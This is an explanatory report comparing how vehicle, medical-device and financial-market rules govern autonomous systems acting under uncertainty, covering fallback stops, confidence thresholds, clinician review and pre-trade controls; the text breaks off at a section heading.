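Suppose a camera works as intended, but spray from a lorry hides a stationary car. Nothing has broken, so ISO 26262 offers little help. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when a function works correctly but is inadequate for the situation, as well as harm from foreseeable misuse. Perception uncertainty is one of its main subjects. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as spray at dusk, that turn a sensor's limitations into dangerous behaviour. They can then improve the sensor, add one of a different kind or exclude the condition from the operational design domain. They must also search for dangerous combinations that nobody has yet identified, which is harder because no list of tests can prove the search complete.

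The cause may instead lie in a machine-learning component. A neural network might receive a usable image of the stationary car and still miss it because its training data contained few wet roads. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts the other two ISO standards to AI components. It covers issues including whether the training data represent the intended conditions and how the component behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Applying it should reveal defects such as a network outputting 99% confidence that a lane is empty when it is often wrong in heavy rain.

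UL 4600 is a standard for safety cases, the overall arguments that autonomous products are acceptably safe. It prescribes topics that the argument must address but does not dictate the design. For heavy rain, a developer would have to connect the evidence about faulty hardware, limited sensors and the neural network, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer also has to monitor whether the assumptions hold in service. If the safety case assumed that the vehicle would fail to detect the road once in a million kilometres and it happens ten times as often, the argument needs revision even if nobody has crashed.

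These standards can supply much of the evidence for a UN safety case. Another standard, ISO 23793-1, covers the stop itself. It distinguishes a stop in the traffic lane from a stop on the shoulder and sets minimum requirements for both, but it does not cover methods for detecting the need to stop, according to a summary from ISO (2024). The whole fallback depends on that detection, so the manufacturer has to address it outside this standard.

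### From heavy rain to a standstill

A car with an ADSF-1 feature might be travelling along a motorway at 100 km/h when a cloudburst begins. Its manufacturer has excluded heavy rain from the operational design domain, and the rain cuts the distance at which the sensors can reliably detect a stationary car from 200 metres to 70.

The system first has to detect the problem. "Heavy rain" is too vague for software, so the manufacturer needs to set a limit on something the car can measure, such as rainfall, the share of laser pulses that return or the distance at which the sensors still agree. The limit has to reflect the car's speed. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs about 91 metres to stop from 100 km/h. If its sensors are reliable only up to 70 metres, it cannot stop in time for a stationary obstacle first detected at that distance. From 80 km/h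 it needs about 60 metres, so the car can remove this danger by slowing down before anyone has taken over.

Detection can also fail. In a cloudburst, a network trained on very few examples of heavy rain may miss the cars ahead and report an empty road with high confidence. A check based on that confidence would not catch the error. A rain sensor, or a test of whether the camera can still detect lane markings at a known distance, provides evidence that does not depend on the network detecting traffic correctly.

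The car next asks the fallback user to drive. UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule for automated lane-keeping, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the system begins a stopping manoeuvre. At 80 km/h, a similar delay would take the car another 220 metres through rain that the manufacturer had excluded. The system therefore has to drive tolerably well outside its domain for a short time, or warn the user before the rain exceeds the limit.

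If the fallback user has fallen asleep, the car must reach a mitigated risk condition. It could pull onto the shoulder if its sensors can confirm that the shoulder is clear, or stop in its lane if they cannot. Stopping in the lane is more dangerous than usual because following drivers also have trouble seeing. Continuing slowly to the next exit might be safer than either, and the draft UN guidance accepts leaving the motorway as an option. The guidance does not rank the options, so the manufacturer has to rank them in advance and defend the ranking in its safety case.

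Once the car has stopped, it applies the parking brake and its recorder keeps the relevant data. The manufacturer must report driving outside the operational design domain. If the car stopped on a narrow verge with one wheel in the traffic lane, the manufacturer would not necessarily have to report that as a failed fallback.

### China, California and the US federal government

China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, specifies more precisely where the car should stop. The government published it on 30 July 2026, and according to GlobalAutoRegs it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. When a fallback user fails to take over from a Level 3 system, the system must be capable of changing lanes and must aim to stop the vehicle at the roadside without obstructing traffic. The vehicle may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes it unsafe to stop at the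 roadside. A Level 4 system must stop the vehicle in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is. In both cases the vehicle switches on its hazard lights.

In the rain example, China's rules would not allow a Level 3 car to have software that can only stop in its lane. This improves on the UN rules, although changing lanes with failing sensors is also dangerous. China's rules also prevent the driver from reactivating the system until the powertrain has been restarted, which stops the car from alternating between brief stops and further attempts to drive through the same storm.

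California has gone further in regulating what happens around a stopped vehicle. Its rules already required manufacturers to identify conditions, such as fog and wet roads, in which their vehicles cannot drive reliably. After stationary Cruise and Waymo vehicles obstructed streets, the state passed a law to help emergency services deal with driverless cars. Since July 2026, companies operating cars with no human driver on board must provide a telephone line for emergency services and a two-way voice link in each vehicle. When emergency officials send an electronic notice closing off an area, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. The state's 2026 regulations also cover the qualifications and training of remote staff.

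A remote driver controls the vehicle, while a remote assistant gives information to a system that continues to drive itself. If the car in the rain cannot distinguish a puddle from a hole, an assistant may be able to help, provided the storm has not cut the data connection. A UK paper for the October 2026 meeting suggested that the UN group might develop requirements for how a system should perform when expected remote support does not arrive. Until such requirements exist, a manufacturer that relies on remote help has to address its absence in the safety case.

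The United States has no federal requirement equivalent to the mitigated risk condition. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA states that they may already deploy automated vehicles on public roads if the vehicles comply with existing federal safety standards and state law. The agency can investigate defects and order recalls afterwards. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) observes that the federal standards mainly assume a human driver. For example, they require windscreen wipers so that a person can see through rain, but require nothing similar for a driving system's cameras and lasers. In September 2025 NHTSA announced plans to adapt several standards, including those on wiping and defrosting, to vehicles without manual controls. Relaxing the wiper rule makes sense for a car with no driver, but it does not ensure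 that the car's sensors work in rain.

NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it opened a consultation, planned to last a year, on possible chapters about safety cases, remote assistance, driverless deployment and other topics. It has asked to renew its crash-reporting programme for three years, with fewer burdens on companies. For now, a US manufacturer whose car stops unsafely in heavy rain faces scrutiny mainly after the event, from federal investigators, state authorities and the courts.

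### Does any rule set a confidence threshold?

None of these rules appears to require a confidence figure for individual decisions. The official descriptions of the UN rules, their published amendments and the draft guidance mention no minimum probability that a lane is clear before a vehicle may drive on. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a draft built around the safety case instead of a single "bright-line performance metric". China's fallback requirements cover manoeuvres and stopping places, and California's cover equipment, people and response times. The four engineering standards do not set a universal confidence threshold either.

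Some of these documents set numerical limits, but on other things. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an annex to GTR No. 26 sets a deceleration threshold of 4 metres per second squared, which concerns how hard the vehicle brakes. The hardware target in ISO 26262 concerns how often components fail, but a system can still misclassify a pedestrian as a shadow when its camera's electronics work perfectly.

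Regulators have good reasons not to impose a common confidence threshold. The UN group's terms of reference require performance-based, technology-neutral rules, but confidence scores depend on a system's design. A score of 0.99 may mean one error in a hundred in one company's system and one in ten in another's. Under Chow's rule, the right threshold also varies with the action and the fallback.

Some designs may offer no obvious place to apply a threshold. Japan has asked the UN group to consider end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to choosing an action. Investigators of the Tempe crash could follow the changing labels and predicted paths because Uber's software produced them as separate steps. An end-to-end model does not have to produce such labels, and Japan's paper lists the difficulty of finding the cause of an accident as a concern.

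A manufacturer may set its own thresholds and defend them in the safety case, and an approval authority can question them. But a car with low confidence about one object on a dry, familiar road is still within its operational design domain, and no specific confidence rule requires it to slow down. It is subject only to the general duties to detect and respond to hazards, avoid collisions and pose no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer largely decides whether to use the car's uncertainty to meet those duties.

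## What medical rules require of devices that decide without a clinician

While rules for automated vehicles focus on how the vehicle stops, medical rules focus on what the manufacturer proves before selling a product and whether a clinician reviews the software's decisions before they affect the patient. Two kinds of device already work without that review: software that screens photographs of the eye for disease, and controllers that adjust insulin for people with diabetes. Utah is now trying a third, software that renews prescriptions.

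### From intended use to monitoring

A manufacturer must first state a product's intended use, which covers what it is for, who will operate it and on which patients. Much of the later regulation depends on this statement. A program that marks suspicious areas on a scan for a radiologist might contain the same neural network as one that tells a patient she is healthy, but the second needs stronger evidence because nobody checks its answer.

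In the United States, the FDA places each device in one of three classes. A printed eye chart is in Class I, the lowest. A new type of device automatically goes into Class III, the highest. The FDA can move it to Class II if it finds that requirements written for that type, called special controls, would make it reasonably safe and effective. Once the FDA has classified the first product this way, a competitor can get clearance by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to the first. Both retinal screening software and insulin controllers are in Class II.

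Manufacturers usually manage risk under the international standard ISO 14971. For an insulin controller, one hazard is an overdose while the patient sleeps. The manufacturer traces the events that could cause it, such as a sensor reading that is far too high, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then reduces the risk, preferably through the design itself, such as by capping the hourly dose. Protective measures such as alarms are the second choice, and warnings in the manual are the last. The manufacturer must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and revise the analysis as complaints and injury reports arrive from users.

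ISO 14971 leaves the criteria for acceptable risk to the manufacturer. A confidence gate would be a legitimate way to reduce a risk, but the standard does not require one. Risk estimates made under the standard describe how often a harm is expected to occur across all uses of the product. The clinical evidence that regulators ask for before marketing is also aggregate, since it comes from groups of patients.

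### Where advice ends and a device begins

Much medical software only advises clinicians. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, US law has exempted some of this software from device regulation, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains where the exemption ends. The software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a continuous glucose trace.
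- It works from medical information of the kind clinicians use in caring for a patient, such as a diagnosis or a single laboratory result.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing it.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

Retinal screening software fails the first condition because it analyses images, and an insulin controller fails it because it analyses a glucose trace. Software that advises patients directly is also a device, since the exemption covers only advice to professionals.

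Whether a program must meet device requirements also depends on how urgent the decision is. A program that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk for a clinician to consider can avoid these requirements, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours cannot. The FDA reasons that a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that people over-rely on automated suggestions more when hurried.

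The guidance also recommends that the software show the clinician what is unknown about the patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected data. In one of the FDA's examples, a program uses daily step counts to suggest follow-up for people with chronic lung disease. It reports how many days of data are missing and whether the counts vary widely, so a clinician can see whether a suggestion rests on three days of data or sixty. Oddly, this recommendation applies to software that leaves the decision to a clinician, who could look up the gaps in the record anyway.

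Another part of the guidance makes uncertainty harder to see. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A clinician can see from a list of three antibiotics that the choice is open, but not from a single name, and the software itself has to rule out the alternatives as inappropriate.

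The FDA issued this version on 29 January 2026. It replaced one from 6 January, which had replaced the 2022 guidance, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes. In September the FDA still listed the 29 January version as final. Like all FDA guidance, it is not binding, but the four conditions are law.

### Retinal screening

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening result for diabetic retinopathy without a clinician interpreting the image. The disease damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye and can cause blindness, and many people with diabetes miss the regular eye examinations they need. Staff in an ordinary clinic photograph both eyes, and the software returns either a referral to an eye specialist or a recommendation to test again in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to analyse, it returns no diagnosis and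 prompts staff to take new ones.

*Diagnostic Devices*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), sets the special controls for this type of software. They require clinical tests that measure sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the software flags), specificity (the share of people without it whom the software clears), positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who have the disease) and negative predictive value (the share of cleared patients who do not). The manufacturer must report a confidence interval for each figure, a range that allows for chance in the choice of patients. It must also measure how much results vary with the operator and the camera, train operators to take good photographs, and warn them about conditions that spoil an image.

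None of these controls requires the software to reject a poor photograph or report a confidence level with its result. IDx-DR rejects poor photographs because its manufacturer designed it to. The FDA has since cleared a competitor, EyeArt (*K200667*, 2020), and a later version of IDx-DR (*K203629*, 2021) under the same regulation.

Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind IDx-DR, and colleagues published the device's pivotal trial in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care sites. Clinic staff with no experience of retinal photography took the pictures after brief training. For comparison, professional photographers took wider images and scans of the retina's layers, and a reading centre in Wisconsin graded them.

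The reading centre could grade 852 participants, and the software returned a result for 819 of them, a coverage of 96%. It flagged 173 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. The trial had recruited extra patients at high risk, and adjusting for this gave a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5%. The confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could have been below the target.

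These averages are a poor guide to how far to trust a particular result. In the trial, 238 people received a positive result, and 173 of them (73%) had the disease. If a clinic used the same software on 1,000 patients of whom only 100 had the disease, then at the same sensitivity and specificity it would flag about 87 of the 100 and about 95 of the 900 healthy patients. A positive result would be right less than half the time, yet patients would see the same wording as in the trial. A false alarm here usually means an unnecessary visit to a specialist, while a missed case can lead to blindness, so by Chow's rule it is reasonable to refer people on fairly weak evidence. But the 25 people whom the software wrongly cleared in the trial had no sign that their result was less certain than anyone else's.

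The image check applies to each case and prevents a diagnosis from a blurred photograph, but it tests only whether the photograph is usable. A sharp photograph of borderline disease passes the check and receives a firm yes or no.

Later studies give reasons both to be cautious about such software and to use it. In 2021 Lee and colleagues ran seven retinal screening algorithms on photographs from nearly 24,000 US veterans. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and specificity from 60% to 84%. Good results in a manufacturer's trial may therefore not carry over to another population, though the study can't be used to judge any particular device because Lee and colleagues did not publish which result belonged to which product. In a randomised trial that Wolf and colleagues published in 2024, 164 young people with diabetes received either an autonomous test at their diabetes clinic or a referral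 to an eye specialist. Everyone in the first group completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of the second, so requiring a specialist for every test would have left most of these patients unexamined.

### Automated insulin dosing

An automated insulin system makes treatment decisions every few minutes, even while the patient sleeps. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose, a controller calculates the dose and a pump delivers it. The FDA classified the first controller of this type, Tandem's Control-IQ, in December 2019. It published the special controls for this type in *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022).

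These controls regulate the device's behaviour in more detail than the ones for retinal software. The manufacturer must show that treatment remains safe when the controller loses contact with the sensor or pump, and when contact returns. The controller must keep operating safely if it receives data outside specified limits. The connected devices must report their condition to the controller, including battery level, the remaining life of the sensor and any errors. The controller must record its commands, alarms, malfunctions and lost connections so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. It may use only sensors and pumps that the FDA has cleared for this purpose, unless the agency accepts an alternative.

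The manufacturer chooses what the system does when the signal disappears. In December 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared the algorithm of one such system, Omnipod 5, under the same regulation. After 20 minutes without sensor data, Omnipod 5 enters a limited mode, according to a clearance summary on the website of Innolitics, a medical software consultancy. In this mode it delivers no more than the basal rate, the steady background dose that the user programmed. It returns to full automation when it receives a valid reading.

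The background dose is a sensible fallback because it reduces the risks of both stopping insulin and continuing to calculate doses from an old reading. Without insulin, a person with type 1 diabetes can develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood, within hours. Calculating doses from an old reading could cause an overdose. The background dose can still be too much for someone whose glucose is falling after exercise.

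A wrong reading is harder to handle than a missing one. Suppose a patient's glucose is 180 mg/dL and the sensor reports 240. The number is plausible and arrives on time without an error message, so the checks for lost contact and out-of-range data do not catch it. The controller may then give insulin the patient does not need. The FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled in 2025 read too low, which would lead a controller to give too little insulin.

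The main protection against such errors is the accuracy of the sensor, which the FDA regulates through separate special controls in its *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022). One of them requires the manufacturer to show, with 95% confidence, that more than 87% of readings fall within 20% of a reference measurement. A sensor that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day. If it only just met this requirement, about 37 of them could be wrong by more than 20%. Further limits make very large errors rarer, but the controller cannot identify the inaccurate readings unless the sensor detects the problem and reports it.

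IEC 60601-1-10 is the general standard for physiologic closed-loop controllers, devices that measure something in the body and adjust treatment to keep it near a target. Some of them control breathing support or anaesthesia. Developers must consider how the loop behaves when measurements are delayed, noisy or wrong, and what the device falls back to when it cannot continue. The standard governs how engineers develop the controller but does not require the controller to estimate its own confidence. A well-designed controller can do without that estimate if its dose limits keep every likely sensor error from causing serious harm.

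### The EU AI Act

In the European Union, medical software must satisfy the medical device rules. The AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including AI-based medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and the provider must declare the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has set in advance. These thresholds apply to the test results, not to the system's confidence in each output. For example, a provider might require 85% sensitivity before releasing the product. Software that meets this threshold could still issue every individual result, however doubtful.

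Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people assigned to oversee a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The oversight measures depend on the system's risk, autonomy and context of use, and the Act does not require a person to approve each medical decision. An insulin controller with a manual mode could therefore comply, even though its user can do little to oversee it while asleep.

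Amendments to the Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for other high-risk AI now apply from 2 December 2027. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which these duties would not apply to them directly.

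### Software that prescribes

Utah's pilot is much broader than a retinal screener, which answers one question, or an insulin controller, which adjusts one drug. It covers 192 drugs, according to LaRocco and colleagues, and uses software from a company called Doctronic. The software handles only renewals, so a clinician has already chosen the drug. When Utah announced the pilot in January 2026, Politico reported that it excluded pain medication, attention deficit disorder drugs and injections, and that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software could act alone in that class.

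The initial review can expose common errors but not rare ones. If physicians found no mistakes in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Over 100,000 renewals, that rate would mean about 1,200 mistakes. Some would be harmless, such as renewing a drug a month early, but others might involve a patient whose kidney function had declined since the last prescription.

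Doctronic has said that its software passes a case to a physician if there is any uncertainty. No medical judgement is entirely certain, so the software needs a threshold to avoid sending almost every patient to a physician. The value of that threshold depends on the drug. Delaying a renewal of an epilepsy drug can lead to a seizure, while a few days without a statin, which lowers cholesterol, rarely matters. Passing on uncertain cases protects patients only if the software's confidence is lower in the cases it gets wrong.

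The company reported before the pilot that its treatment plans had matched those of physicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, all but four. This is weak evidence about renewals because urgent care is a different task, the company produced the figure itself, and a physician and a program can agree on a wrong answer.

The legal status of software that prescribes without a clinician is unsettled. The FDA regulates devices but not the practice of medicine, and Utah has treated prescription renewal as something a state can permit. But software that decides whether a patient receives a drug does more than support a professional's judgement, so the exemption for decision support does not cover it. LaRocco and colleagues report that the FDA has not cleared any autonomous prescribing service.

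The Healthy Technology Act (H.R. 238), a federal bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would allow an AI system to count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs. The bill's text requires both a state statute that lets the system prescribe the drug and FDA clearance, approval or authorisation of the system, although LaRocco and colleagues describe authorisation by either a state or the FDA as sufficient. The bill sets no requirements for confidence, escalation or review, so those would have to come from the state or from the FDA's conditions for the device.

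Clinical evidence on autonomous prescribing is scarce. LaRocco and colleagues know of only one published prospective trial, daGOAT, which Chen and colleagues reported in 2025. Its patients were at risk of graft-versus-host disease, in which immune cells from a transplant attack the recipient's body. An algorithm analysed laboratory data and prescribed an immune-suppressing drug unless a physician vetoed the decision.

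Escalation holds an uncertain case until a physician responds, whereas a veto lets treatment go ahead unless a physician objects, so an inattentive physician has the same effect as one who agrees. However, a veto covers every prescription, including those about which the algorithm is confident but wrong. It works best when physicians have the time and information to examine each decision, as they might in a transplant unit with few patients. Providing both is much harder in a service that renews thousands of prescriptions a day.

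### Which rules act on the individual case?

None of these rules requires an autonomous medical device to calculate a calibrated confidence for each decision and refrain from acting when that confidence is too low. Some require simpler checks of the data or the connection in individual cases.

| Rule or programme | What it requires of average performance | What happens in an individual case |
|---|---|---|
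| US special controls for retinal software | Sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, with confidence intervals | No required check; IDx-DR rejects poor images by design |
| US special controls for insulin controllers | Clinical data from representative patients and situations | Safe operation when contact fails or data fall outside set limits |
| US guidance on decision support | A description of how the developer validated the software | Missing or unexpected data shown to the clinician (recommended) |
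| EU AI Act | Declared accuracy and tests against thresholds set in advance | A person can override or stop the system |
| Utah pilot | Physician review of the first 250 renewals in each class | Escalation when the software is uncertain, according to the company |

Only Utah's pilot uses the agent's own uncertainty to determine whether it acts, and the public description of that mechanism comes from the company that built it. Of the rest, the insulin rule is the strongest because it is binding and applies during use. It takes effect when there is evidence that something is wrong with the data, regardless of the controller's confidence in its dose.

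The FDA's main document on AI in devices has so far focused on average performance. The document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is draft guidance published in January 2025 that follows a product from design through use (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). LaRocco and colleagues object that it relies on overall accuracy, results for patient subgroups, and model cards, which are short summaries of how a developer trained and tested a model. All of these describe the software as it was when tested. LaRocco and colleagues also note that the draft assumes a person will interpret the output and make the clinical decision, which leaves fully autonomous systems largely unaddressed.

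The draft does not appear to have been finalized. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on its B-list, which is for documents the agency will publish if resources permit. That fiscal year ended on 30 September 2026.

### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

Calibration does appear in a newer FDA document, a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces text or other open-ended output. The agency published the paper on 18 August 2026 and invited comments until 19 October (FDA, 2026). It has no legal force and is not even draft guidance. Formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

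The FDA's discussion paper classifies software by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of its examples. Software that autonomously prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks lower than software that autonomously starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Software that advises a patient on adjusting background insulin ranks high even though it only supplies information. The FDA would expect more evidence as the risk rises, but Covington points out that the paper does not specify how much each level would need.

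One of ten proposed areas for testing covers calibration, uncertainty and deferral to clinicians. False confidence about contested or outdated medical information would count as a safety failure. Another area tests whether agents that carry out several steps stop for human approval before doing something irreversible. When software decides whether to send a patient for urgent care, the FDA would also count errors in both directions, so software that sends everyone to the emergency department would fail, as would software that reassures everyone. Chow's rule likewise penalizes excessive caution.

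Testing a device's calibration does not require the device to hold back when its confidence is low. A manufacturer could show that its software's confidence was accurate across thousands of test conversations without making any action depend on it. Complete testing would also be difficult. The FDA concedes that generative devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the usual sampling to be practical (quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, 2026).

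For this reason the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers might repeat the original tests at intervals, have clinicians review samples of real output, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics strongly favours this approach, arguing that a trial tests one version of a product months before launch, while monitoring finds failures that nobody predicted. The consultancy sells its services to companies that would benefit from cheaper trials, but the argument has some force. Patients bear the risk while the evidence accumulates, however, so the approach suits a device that suggests treatments for a rash better than one that treats strokes.

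Monitoring may be unavoidable in any case, because many of these devices run on large general-purpose models from other companies. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the supplier's updates can change a device's performance without any action by its manufacturer. A confidence threshold set for the old version might then let through far more errors than the manufacturer intended. The FDA has asked how manufacturers should detect such changes, and whether some of them should require its permission first.

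## What market rules require of trading algorithms

Financial regulators largely let trading firms choose their own strategies. A program may buy shares because of a price trend, a news headline or a random number, as long as it doesn't manipulate the market, and it doesn't need a regulator's approval before use. The rules focus on what happens between the program and the exchange. Every order must pass automatic checks, which regulators call pre-trade controls, before it reaches the market. The program cannot override these checks, and someone at the firm must be able to stop the program if it malfunctions.

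### The US market access rule

In 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 for brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange, for themselves or for customers. Some brokers had been letting customers' programs trade under the broker's name without any checks. The rule, introduced in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), requires brokers to have controls that systematically limit their financial exposure.

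The broker must block any order that would take it or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit. It must also reject orders whose price or size falls outside set limits, and orders that appear to be duplicates. The rule doesn't specify numerical limits, so each broker chooses limits to suit its business. A hedge fund that trades through the broker cannot relax these limits, because the broker must keep direct and exclusive control of its checks.

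The rule also requires brokers to avoid endangering other market participants and the stability of the financial system, according to *Market Access*, a guide from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that supervises US brokers. Brokers test their controls periodically, and FINRA's *Market Access Rule* says the chief executive signs a certificate each year based on these tests.

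### The EU regulation on algorithmic trading

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) is more detailed and covers trading algorithms from development to daily use. The United Kingdom kept a version of it after leaving the EU.

Before using an algorithm that executes orders, a firm must test it away from the live market. The tests must show that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working in stressed markets. A person chosen by senior management then authorises its use. The firm must also set limits in advance on the number of securities the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of exchanges it uses.

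The European Securities and Markets Authority's (ESMA) *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) lists five kinds of pre-trade control that apply to a running algorithm's orders: price collars, maximum order values, maximum order volumes, message limits and limits on repeated execution. The last disables a strategy after a set number of repetitions until a member of staff switches it back on.

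The trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk function must also monitor it in real time, and alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that triggers them. At the rate Knight Capital's faulty router traded in 2012, about 7,500 trades would go through in five seconds. The automatic limits therefore have to contain the damage until somebody reacts.

That person needs a way to stop the trading. The regulation's "kill functionality" is the ability to immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. The firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client produced each order, so that it can cancel the faulty ones and leave the rest. Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades. A program that is still running can also send new orders, so the firm must be able to switch the algorithm off too. Rule 15c3-5 does not mention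 a kill function, but a US broker would struggle to control its risks without one.

Each year the firm's risk managers must assess its algorithms, controls and compliance, and senior management must approve their report. The assessment includes a stress test at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. This tests whether the systems can handle the load, but not whether the algorithm would still make sensible decisions on such a day. That depends on how realistic the firm's earlier tests were.

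### One order through the checks

Suppose a US broker runs a program that uses a language model to read the news. A headline appears about a company whose shares last traded at $50.00, and the program generates an order to buy 8,000 shares at up to $50.10 each. The table shows whether the order stays within each of a set of invented limits.

| Check | The firm's limit | This order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
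| Price | No more than 3% above the last trade, or $51.50 | $50.10 | Passes |
| Number of shares | 10,000 | 8,000 | Passes |
| Value | $500,000 | $400,800 | Passes |
| Capital | $5 million of open positions for this program | $3.2 million before the order, about $3.6 million after | Passes |
| Message rate | 100 messages a second | 16 in the busiest second | Passes |
| Repetition | 50 executions before a person must re-enable the strategy | The seventh | Passes |

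Each check catches a different kind of error. An order entered at $501.00 instead of $50.10 because of a misplaced decimal point would fail the price check, and one with an extra zero on the number of shares would fail the size checks. The message limit would stop a program stuck in a loop of sending and cancelling orders. The capital limit applies to the total across orders, so it can block an order that is normal by itself.

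To avoid pushing up the price, the program splits its parent order into 16 child orders of 500 shares each. ESMA expects EU firms to check the parent order and the running total as well as each child order. Checking the running total would let the firm's system block a seventeenth child order, but Knight's router had no such check.

The program cannot send an order that fails a check. The EU regulation lets a person override the block, but only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after the risk function has verified it and a designated individual has authorised it.

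### Price bands and trading halts

Exchanges apply a second set of limits, which hold even if the broker has configured its own incorrectly. US exchanges introduced price bands for individual shares after the flash crash of 2010. For most large companies, the band normally extends 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $50, no trade can take place below $47.50 or above $52.50. The order for 8,000 shares passes this check too. If bids or offers stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

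Other halts cover the whole US stock market. Before 3:25 p.m., trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. The 7% halt stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

EU law requires exchanges to have circuit breakers, which halt or restrict trading, but leaves them to set many of the details. In April 2025 ESMA published a revised technical standard for exchanges with new requirements for circuit breakers.

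An exchange can observe the combined effect of many firms' orders, which no single broker can. But its bands respond only to the price, so they can interrupt a fall that is justified by bad news, and they are not triggered by mistaken trading that moves the price slowly or not at all.

### Citigroup's fines and ESMA's response

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. He entered 58 million as the number of units instead of the value, creating a basket worth $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell the shares in portions through the day. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order, and prices fell sharply across Europe, particularly in the Nordic countries.

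In May 2024 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million. The FCA found that the broker had no control that would have rejected the whole basket, and that the trader could dismiss a pop-up warning without reading all the alerts in it. Citigroup's real-time monitoring was also too slow to escalate the problem.

A person made the original error, but the case exposes a weakness in automated execution. The algorithm sold gradually, as intended, but could not assess whether an order to sell $189 billion of shares was plausible. A low limit on total value would have stopped the order without that assessment.

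In 2024, ESMA responded to the crash by organising a joint review with national regulators of firms' pre-trade controls. Most firms had built the controls into their trading, but ESMA reports that their practices often differed and were not always robust. In February 2026, ESMA published a non-binding briefing that sets out what it expects.

Much of the briefing concerns the difference between hard and soft blocks. A soft block warns the trader, who may decide to continue. A hard block stops the order, and the trader must not be able to get around it by changing the limit or splitting the order. Firms must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends adding soft ones at lower thresholds. It also recommends making traders take a deliberate step to override a soft block, such as entering the order again. Citigroup's pop-up would have been a more effective warning under that standard.

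ESMA expects firms to test their controls, count how often each one triggers, and adjust the limits when markets change. A limit that never triggers may be too loose to catch anything, and staff may learn to ignore one that triggers constantly. In its briefing, ESMA also says that firms should consider retesting a machine learning model after changes such as retraining, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large change that nobody has tested.

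The five checks that the EU requires for algorithms do not include a warning about stale data. Such a warning could have stopped the quotes that Knight generated from old test data in October 2011. ESMA mentions warnings about old data feeds, but in a list of suggested controls for firms that do not trade algorithmically. A program may need these warnings more than an experienced trader, who might notice that prices had stopped moving.

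### The FCA's review and FINRA's warnings about AI agents

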